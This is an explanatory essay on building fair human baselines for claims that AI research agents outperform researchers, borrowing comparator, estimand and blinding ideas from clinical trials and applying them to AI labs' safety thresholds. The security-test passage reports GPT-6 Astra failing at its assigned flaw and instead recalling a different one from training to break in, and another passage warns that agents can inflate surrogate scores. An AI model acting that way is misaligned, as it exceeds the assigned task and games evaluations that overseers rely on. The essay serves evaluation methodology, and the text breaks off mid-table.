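# Designing fair human baselines for claims that AI automates research

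## What is compared when AI is said to outperform researchers

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it plan, run and revise experiments by itself. AI companies and outside evaluators test these agents on research tasks, mostly in machine learning, and often compare the results with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Baseliners are the people they recruit to attempt those tasks.

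Whether an agent outperforms human researchers depends on which people took part, how long they worked, what machines they had and how many tries each side got. In a drug trial, the placebo or older drug that the other patients receive is called the comparator. For a research agent, the comparator may be one volunteer, a team, a published record, or a whole laboratory as it worked two years ago, and the same agent can outperform some of these but not others.

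### One cycle of an agent's work

An agent works in a loop. It reads the task, the existing code and any papers or earlier results it can access. It proposes a change, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the score to revise its plan. It repeats this until it uses up its budget, which is the limit on the time, money or computing that one side of the comparison may use.

For example, a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, gives an agent five hours to raise a small language model's score on a benchmark, such as a set of mathematics problems. The small model has had only its basic training. The agent has one Nvidia H100 (a processor used for AI training), internet access and a store of datasets. It decides what training data to build, which training method to use and how to respond to intermediate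 results.

In these comparisons, the agent does not choose the research question. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into producing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out the work on ideas.

A human researcher goes through much the same steps as an AI agent, but is a very different subject to study. An operator can copy an agent, start all the copies at once, stop the ones that go badly and restart them from a saved point, losing only the computing used. A person needs sleep, and also learns from the first attempt at a task, so a second attempt can't be a clean repeat.

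Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that OpenAI ran about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow. If those hours are counted like human working time, they total about 880,000, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Whether to count them that way is part of the dispute over fair comparison.

### Four claims under one headline

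The narrowest claim is that an agent does a set task better than people do. Its proper comparator is a group of people who attempt the same task under stated conditions, but published comparisons are often looser than this. In another of the tests in its system card, OpenAI gives the agent one H100 and asks it to shorten the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent removes:

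score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning a training run about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. This record was achieved with no set budget of hours or machines, so it is a much harder comparator than what a competent engineer could do in an afternoon. Another test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%. The researchers' success rate is 100% by construction, because the test includes only bugs that someone fixed. In MLE-Bench Revised, a set of data-science competitions, OpenAI ranks the agent's solutions against others that an automated system generated with extra computing, so the score has no human comparator.

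A second claim is that the agent does the work more cheaply. To test this, a study must compare the agent's cost with the cost of getting an equally good result from people. The agent's cost can be hard to determine. OpenAI gave no figure for the fluid-flow proof, but Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate of several million to about ten million dollars at customer prices, and a guess of about one million dollars for OpenAI's own computing. An agent that is worse than people at a task can still be the cheaper way to get an adequate answer.

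The claim that an agent can replace a researcher is much stronger. It compares the agent with an employee of a certain grade who does the whole job over months, including the parts that nobody wrote down as a task. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), the company defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". Such a system still needs somebody to define its tasks, so reaching the goal does not show that it can do that person's job. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is a system that could set its own research questions with less supervision.

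The broadest claim is that agents speed up a whole laboratory. The right comparator would be the same laboratory over the same months without the agents, which nobody can observe, so companies compare themselves with their own past. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its report *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, the standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even on his assumptions, any multiplier between two and eight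 seems possible.

Asking staff does not settle how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in their speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of both increases.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next. Faster experiments help a laboratory only to the extent that the rest of its work keeps up, and Gusev and Bernal Neira report that their agents produced results faster than the two of them could check them. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, in which 46% of those whose work AI had sped up spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

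### One researcher and 64 attempts

Even for the narrowest claim, the winner can depend on the rule of comparison. In an invented example, one researcher makes a single eight-hour attempt at a task and scores 60. An agent makes 64 attempts, which average 45, and its best attempt scores 70. Suppose that every attempt uses one H100 for eight hours, and that the researcher costs $100 an hour, the H100 $3 an hour, and running the language model $20 per attempt. The researcher's attempt then costs $824 and each of the agent's attempts $44.

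| Rule of comparison | Researcher | Agent | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 60 | 45 on average | Researcher |
| Best result, no limit on attempts | 60 | 70 | Agent |
| Eight hours from start to finish, any number of machines | 60 | 70 | Agent |
| Eight hours on one H100 | 60 | 45 on average | Researcher |
| $824 each | 60 | Best of 18 attempts | Unknown |
| 64 attempts each | Not measured | 70 | Unknown |

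All six rows describe the same experiment. The equal-money row has no answer because $824 buys the agent 18 attempts, and we can't tell from an average and a maximum whether the best of 18 would pass 60. That depends on how widely the scores vary. The last row has no answer because nobody had 64 researchers attempt the task, or one researcher attempt it 64 times. The researcher's score of 60 comes from a single attempt and might have been 50 on a worse day.

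The agent's 70 also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is the best. This takes almost no work if an automatic test gives a reliable score. But if an expert has to spend half an hour reading each result, the 64 attempts take 32 hours of skilled work, four times what the researcher spent on the task. A company with a reliable automatic score and spare machines is therefore right to use the 70. For research whose quality only becomes clear months later, it would get a result closer to the 45.

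### The resources that can be matched

A study that aims at a fair comparison can try to equalise any of the following:

- human hours, which include the time people spend instructing the agent and checking its output as well as the baseliners' working time;
- wall-clock time, the elapsed time from start to finish, whether or not anyone or anything is working (a calendar week holds about 40 working hours for a person and 168 for an agent);
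- experimental compute, usually in H100 hours (eight hours on one machine and one hour on eight machines give the same total, but only the long run on one machine lets each experiment learn from the last);
- tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of a word, for which people have no equivalent;
- money, which puts salaries, machines and tokens on one scale, at whatever prices the study assumes;
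- scored attempts, meaning submissions whose score comes back in time to improve the next one (MLE-Bench Revised allows up to three);
- prior knowledge, both what the baseliners know of the field and what the model absorbed in training;
- tools, such as software, internet access and, for the people, AI assistance.

Prior knowledge is probably the hardest to equalise, because nobody has a full list of what a model has learned. In a security test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the description of one software flaw and asked for a working attack. The model failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled a different one from its training and used it to break in. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the scores.

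No study can match all eight resources at once, since equalising one usually unbalances another. At the prices in the example, an agent given the same money as the researcher gets 144 H100 hours, while the researcher gets eight. If both get the same number of H100 hours, the agent has less than a tenth of the researcher's money. Which resources to match has to depend on the claim the study is meant to support.

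### Why safety rules depend on the comparison

AI companies have written claims of this kind into their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. A weak comparison can therefore delay a needed precaution or trigger one that isn't needed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if overall AI progress runs at double its expected rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and externally reviewed risk reports.

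Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes to the policy that readers could have taken an earlier wording of the speed test to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the company meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The two differ because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81.

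OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses other comparators. A model reaches the "High" level, which requires stricter security, when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research agent or if it leads to a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A forum post of May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that nobody has defined a generational improvement in measurable terms and that OpenAI certifies the result itself. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after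 the Hugging Face breach*, that the thresholds may soon change.

METR's May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February risk report showed how thin the evidence behind such a decision can be. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Models had come to score near the top of most of its set-task tests, so those tests could no longer settle the matter, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest extra tooling.

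METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems with using this survey as evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have ticked it while putting the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk. Five of them at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then wrote only to those five to clarify what they had meant. Four changed their answer to "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic's summary counted that person as a no. Staff also read on the form that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

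From the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic's follow-up had put strong pressure on its staff. It had a deeper doubt about whether employees can make such judgments at all, since its own trials with software developers had shown that people poorly estimate the effect of AI on their work. The survey had no human baseline in the sense used here, because nobody measured the performance of an entry-level researcher. Each respondent compared the model with an employee they had in mind.

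The survey also addressed only one of the two questions that mattered, which was whether the model could replace researchers. Anthropic had argued that because it could not, the risk from automated research was low. METR answered that AI could take over all the engineering, running and analysis of experiments while people still set the direction. Progress could then accelerate dramatically, with the same dangers, even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

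METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. It recommended that future surveys have more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%". It also advised Anthropic to track measures that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research inputs. By the autumn, METR had assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic itself.

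## How clinical trials choose a fair comparator

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies and have written rules for it. The main set is *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), published by ICH, the international body in which regulators and drug companies agree common standards for testing medicines. ICH asks that the conditions of a comparative trial "not inappropriately favor one treatment over the other", and warns that a badly chosen dose, patient group or outcome can bias the comparison. Most of these rules also apply when comparing an AI research agent with human researchers.

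### A control that answers the question

Patients in a trial may get better for reasons unrelated to the drug. The illness may pass by itself, or they may feel better because they expect to. A control group shows what would have happened without the new treatment. ICH distinguishes several kinds of control, which researchers use to answer different questions.

| Control in a drug trial | Question it answers | Counterpart for an AI research agent |
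|---|---|---|
| Placebo or no treatment | Does the drug do anything? | The starting code, with nobody improving it |
| Another dose of the same drug | Does more of it work better? | The same agent with a smaller or larger budget |
| Active control: a drug known to work | Is the new drug as good as the old one, or better? | Researchers who attempt the same task in the same study |
| External control: patients outside the trial, often treated earlier | Did these patients do better than those? | A published record, or the laboratory two years ago |

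In many placebo-controlled trials, every patient receives the standard therapy plus either the new drug or a placebo. A laboratory could test an AI agent in a similar way, by letting all its researchers keep their usual tools and giving the agent to half of them. This would show how much the agent helps the researchers, but not whether it outperforms them.

ICH accepts external controls only in unusual circumstances, mainly where doctors can predict the course of an illness well enough to know how untreated patients would have fared. It is most sceptical of controls based on doctors' general knowledge of how such patients do, rather than on actual patients, and calls them "particularly treacherous" because general impressions are so often inaccurate. The imagined entry-level researcher in Anthropic's staff survey was this kind of control. OpenAI's comparison with its own researchers in 2024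 is a historical control, which is better defined but has the usual weakness that much else has changed since.

To choose a control, investigators first need to define the estimand, which is the exact quantity the trial sets out to estimate. This became a formal part of trial planning with ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the summary figure. It also covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and complicate the result. According to *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), a summary by the European clinical research network ECRIN, ICH wrote the addendum because trials needed clearer results when such events occur.

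Suppose a patient in a painkiller trial takes a second painkiller halfway through. The investigators can use the patient's final pain score, count the patient as a treatment failure, or estimate what the score would have been without the second drug. All three methods are defensible, and they can produce different results.

The same happens in a human baseline when a baseliner gives up after three hours or the agent's process crashes overnight. A usable estimand for such a study might be the difference in average score between the agent and researchers with at least three years' experience, on these ten tasks, with eight hours and one H100 per attempt, using the last saved result of any attempt that ended early. If the study leaves out the rule for attempts that ended early, somebody has to decide how to treat them after seeing the scores.

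### An adequate dose

A trial can choose an effective drug as its comparator and still be unfair if patients receive it in a form they barely absorb. Amphotericin B is effective against fungal infections, but the gut absorbs it poorly, so doctors usually give it into a vein. Pfizer sponsored trials comparing it with the company's newer drug, fluconazole, in cancer patients with a shortage of white blood cells. Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999) report in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* that 79% of the comparison patients were assigned to take amphotericin B by mouth. In the trials that had tested amphotericin B against placebo, 86% of patients had received it intravenously.

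Three large trials, with 43% of the patients, also combined the results for amphotericin B with those for a third drug, nystatin, which specialists already regarded as ineffective for such patients. Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006), in *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole*, report that neither the investigators nor Pfizer supplied separate results for the three drugs, despite repeated requests. Across all the trials, fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects, but because patients mostly took amphotericin B orally, this did not show whether fluconazole was as good as amphotericin B given properly. Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar problem in a trial of Pfizer's next antifungal drug, voriconazole. Patients took voriconazole for 77 days on average and the comparator for only 10, and the trial did not require the usual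 precautions against the comparator's side effects.

The comparator's dose can also be too high. Mann and Djulbegovic give an example in *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits* (2012), an article in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of testing treatments. In eight trials sponsored by three companies, newer drugs for schizophrenia caused fewer movement disorders than haloperidol, an older drug. All eight trials used a fixed, high dose of haloperidol, 20 mg a day, so the result was predictable.

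For a baseliner, the dose is working time, plus the machines, tools and preparation that make the time useful. Two hours is an underdose if the problem normally takes a good researcher a week. Eight hours can also be too little if the baseliner spends the first five getting unfamiliar software to run. Pooling strong and weak baseliners also weakens the comparator, as pooling did with nystatin. If three specialists average 70 on a task and nine students average 40, their joint average is 47.5, so an agent that scores 50 "outperforms humans" even though it is 20 points behind the specialists.

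When the claim is about cost, a study can make people look too expensive by using more skilled labor or time than the task needs, much as a drug trial can make the comparator look worse by giving too high a dose. The study might, for example, pay a senior specialist for a week to do a job that a junior engineer could do in a day.

ICH advises testing several doses when the right one is uncertain. A human baseline study can do something similar fairly easily by recording the same people's scores after two, eight and 32 hours. Readers can then see whether people were still improving when time ran out.

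### Trials run by the maker

Trials that a drug's maker pays for usually favour that drug. *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon, Gurwitz and colleagues, 1994) examined 56 manufacturer-linked trials of arthritis drugs. The manufacturer's drug was reported as comparable to its rival in 71.4% of the trials, superior in 28.6% and inferior in none. In 22 trials, one drug was reported as less toxic. That drug was nearly always the manufacturer's, but the data supported the claim in only 12 of the 22 trials. Rochon and colleagues found too few independent trials to serve as a comparison, so their figures alone cannot show how much of this pattern came from sponsorship.

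Trials of competing drugs give better evidence of sponsors' influence on results, because two makers can't both be right. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues collected company-funded trials that compared one newer antipsychotic with another. They masked the drug names in 30 abstracts and asked two physicians to judge which drug came out ahead. The physicians chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

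Heres and colleagues then looked for design choices that could have favoured one drug. Some trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had pointed to an optimum of 4–8 mg and more side effects above that. Others capped the rival olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. Some drugs need a slow increase in dose, so a short trial favours those that don't. Most of these choices were subtle, and Heres and colleagues stress that they had no proof that any of them changed a result. Such trials still have some value when taken together. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies and ranked olanzapine ahead of risperidone and risperidone ahead of quetiapine.

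The usual quality checks do not catch an unfair comparator. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of industry sponsorship and concluded that standard assessments of bias cannot explain why sponsored trials give more favourable results. One likely reason is that these assessments cover how investigators ran the trial, not the choice of comparator made before it began. Companies may also withhold trials with unfavourable results, or fund mainly those they expect to favour their products.

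One way to get a fair comparator is to have rival companies design the trial together, but this almost never happens. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* covers 319 trials published in 2011, of which companies funded 182. Only 23 of those had two industry sponsors, and just three compared the sponsors' competing products.

AI companies are often in the position of the drug maker, since they build the agent, choose the tasks and decide which people to compare it with. A company launching a product benefits from a weak human comparator, but a company trying to show that its model is still below a safety threshold benefits from a strong one, such as an excellent researcher with three months and a full set of tools. Readers therefore need to know what result the company wanted as well as who funded the comparison. A simple safeguard is to let someone who doubts the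 claim set the conditions for the human side before any scores exist.

The choice of patients can also bias a trial. If the older drug has already failed many of them, the comparison favours the new one. Doctors had used risperidone for more than five years when companies began testing newer drugs against it, yet trial reports seldom stated whether they excluded patients it had not helped. In a research benchmark, the choice of tasks can create the same bias. A set of problems that people have tried and failed to solve favours the agent, while OpenAI's set of already fixed bugs favours people. Such sets can still be informative. ICH points out that a new drug that helps patients after another has failed is valuable to those patients, even though this does not show that it is better in general.

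### Could the trial have found a difference?

Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding that one drug is better proves that the trial had this ability, but finding no difference doesn't, because both drugs may have worked, neither may have worked, or the measurements may have been too crude to tell.

For depression, anxiety, angina and other conditions that ICH lists, the standard drugs work, but patients on placebo often improve a good deal too, and results vary so much that many well-run trials find no difference between drug and placebo. So when a new antidepressant does as well as an old one in a single trial, it may be because neither had an effect in that trial.

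Some research tasks probably behave the same way. Suppose students and experienced researchers score about the same on a task because luck with a training run's random starting values matters more than skill. An agent can then match the researchers without having any of their expertise. The same is true of a test so easy that nearly everybody gets full marks. A study can check for this by adding a group that should do worse, such as students, or researchers with a quarter of the time. If the experts don't beat that group, the task can't support a claim about expert performance.

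Many claims about AI are that it performs "on par with experts". In medicine, this kind of claim calls for a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Investigators must set the margin before the trial, and it can't be larger than the smallest benefit over placebo that the old drug reliably gives, since a new drug that fell short by that much might have no effect at all. The margin is usually much smaller, because doctors want to keep most of the benefit.

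Suppose the starting code for a task scores 40 and experienced researchers reliably add at least 12 points in eight hours. The margin then has to be below 12, and for a claim of near-parity it might be 4. The study reports the agent's average score minus the researchers', with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| Agent minus researchers, 95% confidence interval | Conclusion with a margin of 4 points |
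|---|---|
| −9 to +3 | Parity not shown: the agent may be 9 points worse |
| −3 to +5 | Non-inferior |
| −3 to −1 | Non-inferior, though the agent is slightly worse |
| +1 to +7 | The agent is better |

Studies most often mislead with results like those in the first row, where the interval includes zero. They report that the agent performed as well as people because the difference is "not statistically significant", but with few baseliners the interval will nearly always be this wide.

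A loose non-inferiority margin has much the same effect. Heres and colleagues found trials whose sponsors counted a drug as equivalent if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect. By that standard, an agent that added 7.5 points to the starting code's score would count as equivalent to researchers who added 12. Some investigators set a proper margin and then disregard it. In a voriconazole trial that Jørgensen and colleagues examined, the drug failed the investigators' own non-inferiority test and was significantly worse under their planned analysis. The investigators nevertheless called it "a suitable alternative" in the abstract.

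Careless work also makes superiority harder to show and non-inferiority easier. If patients skip their pills or doctors admit people who don't have the disease, the two groups' results become more alike. A company that wants to prove its drug superior therefore has a strong reason to run the trial well, but one that only wants to show non-inferiority can benefit from a sloppy trial. Similarly, noisy scoring makes it harder to show that an agent beats researchers and easier to make it look equal to them. Tired or indifferent baseliners are a worse problem because they help the agent with both kinds of claim.

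### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

In 1967 two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, argued that most trials were badly designed because investigators had not decided which of two problems they wanted to solve. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment works as a theory predicts. A pragmatic trial helps somebody choose between treatments as doctors would use them in practice.

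Zwarenstein's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, in the James Lind Library, describes a trial with two groups of cancer patients. The first group receives 30 days of a drug meant to make their tumours more sensitive to radiation, and then radiotherapy. The second receives radiotherapy alone, and when it should start depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. If the question is whether the drug makes radiation more effective, the second group should also wait 30 days, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. If the question is which treatment to give, the second group should start radiotherapy at once, because no doctor would make a patient wait a month for nothing.

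Both designs are fair, and they can easily give opposite results. The sensitising drug might make the radiation more effective and still be a bad choice, because the tumour grows during the month of delay.

Most disputes over comparing agents with researchers involve the distinction between explanatory and pragmatic questions. Whether a model designs better experiments than people do is an explanatory question, so a study should give both sides the same hours and machines, even if the agent then has to work in a way that nobody would choose in practice. Whether a laboratory should hand over a task is a pragmatic question, so the study should compare the agent with present practice. It should let the agent run through the night on as many machines as the laboratory would pay for, and let the researchers use the AI tools they normally use. Giving both sides equal budgets also usually suits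 a pragmatic question.

The choice between an explanatory and a pragmatic trial affects many other parts of the design. According to *Making trials matter*, explanatory trials take place in well-resourced settings with highly selected patients and close supervision, while pragmatic trials take place in normal practice with little selection. For example, an explanatory trial may exclude people who took their pills irregularly during an initial test period, but a pragmatic trial keeps them because patients in normal practice also take pills irregularly.

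The most important example is how a trial counts dropouts. Schwartz and Lellouch argued that a pragmatic trial should count all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished the treatment. Doctors now expect this analysis, called intention to treat, in nearly every trial, partly because of a trial of the drug Anturane that left some patients out of its results. When analysts working for the US Food and Drug Administration put those patients back, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. An AI study does the same thing as the Anturane trial if it leaves out the agent's crashed runs or the baseliners who gave up.

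Schwartz and Lellouch also had an idea about sample size that medicine has largely ignored. Someone who only has to choose between two treatments loses nothing by picking either if they are equally good, so the only serious error is picking the worse one. A trial designed to avoid only that error needs fewer than half the usual number of patients. Zwarenstein suggests that the idea never caught on because companies need to prove small advantages over their competitors. Since skilled baseliners are expensive, the smaller trial might suit a laboratory that is deciding whether to use an agent, but it isn't designed to support a public claim of superiority.

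### Surgeons and learning curves

The outcome of an operation depends heavily on the surgeon's experience with it, whereas a pill works about the same whoever gives it. In an ordinary surgical trial, each surgeon performs both operations, and patients are assigned to one or the other at random. But most surgeons have done one of the two far more often. If they are still learning keyhole surgery, for example, it will look worse in the trial than it will in a few years. If they are enthusiasts who have trained in it, the bias goes the other way.

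An expertise-based trial assigns patients at random to surgeons instead of to operations, so that each surgeon performs only the operation he or she does regularly. But this design mixes differences between surgeons with differences between operations. If a hospital's most talented surgeons prefer the keyhole method, part of its success is due to their skill.

Baseliners often work under conditions designed for an agent, such as a bare command line, an unfamiliar code base and a scoring script they have never seen. They are still learning the set-up, while the agent's developers may have spent months adjusting the agent to it. A study that followed the expertise-based design would let people use their own editors and libraries, work in their usual way, and do a practice task first. It would also have to give the agent software that suits it, because an agent in a hastily built set-up is a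 poor comparator too. The study would then compare a person and a model that each have tools suited to them. For most decisions that is the more useful comparison, although it can't separate a person's skill from the quality of the tools.

### Genuine uncertainty

Doctors may ethically assign patients to treatments by chance only if they do not know which treatment is better, a state called equipoise. In 1946, when the British Medical Research Council planned its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis of the lungs, no controlled trial had shown any treatment to be useful, and one had found that gold salts did more harm than good. Patients often recovered with bed rest alone, so it was acceptable to give half of the trial's patients only bed rest. Once streptomycin had been shown to work, using the same control group could not have been justified.

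Many later trials ignored this. Mann and Djulbegovic cite a review of 102 trials of modern drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, 81 of which used a placebo although effective drugs existed. The reviewers counted 9,224 control-group patients with highly active disease who went without potentially helpful treatment. Besides harming these patients, the placebo trials gave little help to doctors, who want to know whether a new drug works better than the one they already prescribe.

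The scientific side of equipoise applies to human baselines, but the ethical side hardly does, because a poor score doesn't harm a baseliner the way an inferior treatment harms a patient. If everybody who knows the field can predict the winner, the study adds little. A comparison with people who have no AI tools was natural in 2022. Now that most researchers use such tools, it resembles a placebo trial for a condition that already has a good treatment. It can still answer an explanatory question about what a model can do by itself, but it doesn't help a research director choose between an agent and today's AI-assisted researchers.

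Mann and Djulbegovic think the choice of comparator involves values as well as evidence, so a formula could not settle it. They recommend that investigators first review all earlier trials of the same question, and that patients and clinicians help choose the comparator. For AI research, the equivalent would be to consult the laboratory managers and safety officials who will act on the result.

### Outcomes and blinding

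A trial's choice of outcome can determine which of two treatments looks better. In ICH's example of painkillers after dental work, a trial that puts most weight on the first hour favours the drug that acts fastest, while one that puts more weight on later hours favours the drug that lasts longest. Similarly, an AI agent that starts work within seconds has an early advantage over a person who spends the first hour reading, but that advantage may shrink or vanish by the end of the day.

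The definition of an outcome can decide a trial's result. One of the voriconazole trials measured kidney damage by creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The investigators counted patients whose creatinine had risen by half, and found 43 on voriconazole and 80 on the comparator. When Jørgensen and colleagues used the more usual definition, a doubling of creatinine, the counts were 29 on voriconazole and 32 on the comparator.

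Creatinine is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, whether their kidneys keep working. Explanatory trials often use surrogates because they can be measured quickly in every patient, whereas few patients may die or lose a kidney during the trial. Benchmark scores are also surrogates. A laboratory wants research that holds up and leads to further results, but it measures the speed of a training run because that number is available the same evening. Surrogates are most likely to mislead when one side of the comparison can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome it stands for, and an agent that tries hundreds of variations against one score is well placed to do that.

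When an outcome calls for judgment, it matters whether the judge knows which treatment each patient received. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know. Blinding predates the modern trial. In 1780s Paris, Franz Mesmer offered to prove his cures by "animal magnetism" by drawing lots to assign similar patients to him or to ordinary doctors, then comparing the results. Everyone would have known which patients were his. A royal commission ran blinded tests instead and found no evidence that the magnetism existed. As Zwarenstein notes, the two designs addressed different questions. Mesmer's patients may well have felt better, and his trial would have shown that, but it could not have separated the effect of magnetism from that of his powers of suggestion.

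A human baseline cannot be double-blind, because the baseliners know which side they are on and usually know they are being compared with an AI. This knowledge may make them try harder or give up sooner. When a trial cannot be double-blind, ICH advises at least blinding the evaluator, while recognising that this does not remove the other effects of knowing who is in which group. To blind the evaluators of research reports, the organisers would have to remove names and formatting, and probably rewrite the text in a common style, because experienced readers can often recognise a language model's prose. They can test the blinding by asking the evaluators to guess whether a human or an AI produced each report. If half the reports come from each side and the evaluators guess right much more than half the time, the blinding did not work.

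### Where the parallel with medicine fails

Clinical trials are convincing because they assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has thought of. A study comparing people with language models can't randomly assign a worker to be one or the other. It can give both the same tasks, which removes differences between tasks, but the result still depends on which people took part. They may be volunteers with a free weekend or employees a company could spare, and no statistical method turns them into a random sample of researchers. Randomisation does work for the separate question of how much AI helps people, because a study can randomly choose who may use it. Medical journals already have reporting rules for randomised trials of AI systems.

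A company can also run one agent thousands of times, whereas each patient in a trial is a different person. The numbers look impressive but add less than they seem to. Suppose that scores on a task have a standard deviation of 15 points, both among people and among the agent's runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

√(15²/number of people + 15²/number of runs)

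and the 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side. With five people and ten runs, it is about 16 points each way. A thousand runs reduce it only to 13, and a million runs would reduce it no further, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only five people. With 20 people and a thousand runs it falls to under 7. Extra runs also reveal nothing about tasks outside the study, just as measuring one patient's blood pressure a thousand times reveals nothing about other patients. Copies raise a further problem that has no close medical equivalent, which is whether a side may submit the best of its many attempts.

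A drug stays the same. The amphotericin B in a 1990 trial is the substance pharmacists sell today, so doctors can build on old results. An AI company may replace its agent within months, sometimes before a careful study of it has appeared. Human baselines last longer, and evaluators like to save money by comparing each new model with scores people achieved years earlier, which turns a concurrent control into a historical one. ICH warns that old trials lose their relevance when standards of treatment and diagnosis have changed substantially, and the ordinary tools of AI research have changed a great deal since 2024.

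A human baseline is safest to reuse when people worked without AI on a fixed task and their hours and machines were recorded, since unaided human skill changes slowly. Scores from AI-assisted researchers go out of date about as fast as the assistants do. Even a sound old baseline has a weakness that drug trials don't share, because once the tasks and their solutions are on the internet, the next model may learn them in training, while the people in the baseline saw the problem for the first time.

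## The view that both sides should get the same time, machines and tools

Many evaluators set up a human baseline as a controlled experiment, giving the agent and the baseliners the same task, starting code, machines and hours. They attribute any remaining difference in score to research ability. If the agent wins, better hardware or more time can't be the explanation. Equal conditions are also practical because hours and machines are easy to log, while a comparison by cost changes whenever salaries or prices do.

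Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *RE-Bench* to look for early signs that AI could automate AI research. They argued that if agents do much worse than experts with equivalent resources and conditions, the agents probably cannot automate those experts' work. Doing as well as the experts would not show that agents can automate the work, because set tasks are only part of the job.

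Even when used as intended, a comparison with equal resources can underestimate the potential for automation, because a laboratory doesn't have to give an agent the same resources as a person. An agent that loses with one machine and eight hours might still take over the work if the laboratory can afford a hundred copies. Wijk and colleagues listed the low price of tokens, compared with human labour, among the reasons their results might understate what agents can do.

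### RE-Bench and the curves that crossed

RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering. One is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on the H100. Another is to run small training experiments to predict which settings will suit a much larger training run. Each participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100s and a way to score their own progress. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means matching a strong reference solution that the organisers prepared.

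For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. Eight hours was therefore enough for most people to make progress, though probably not to do their best work. The agents used OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

| Total hours per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The best agents score four times as high as the experts |
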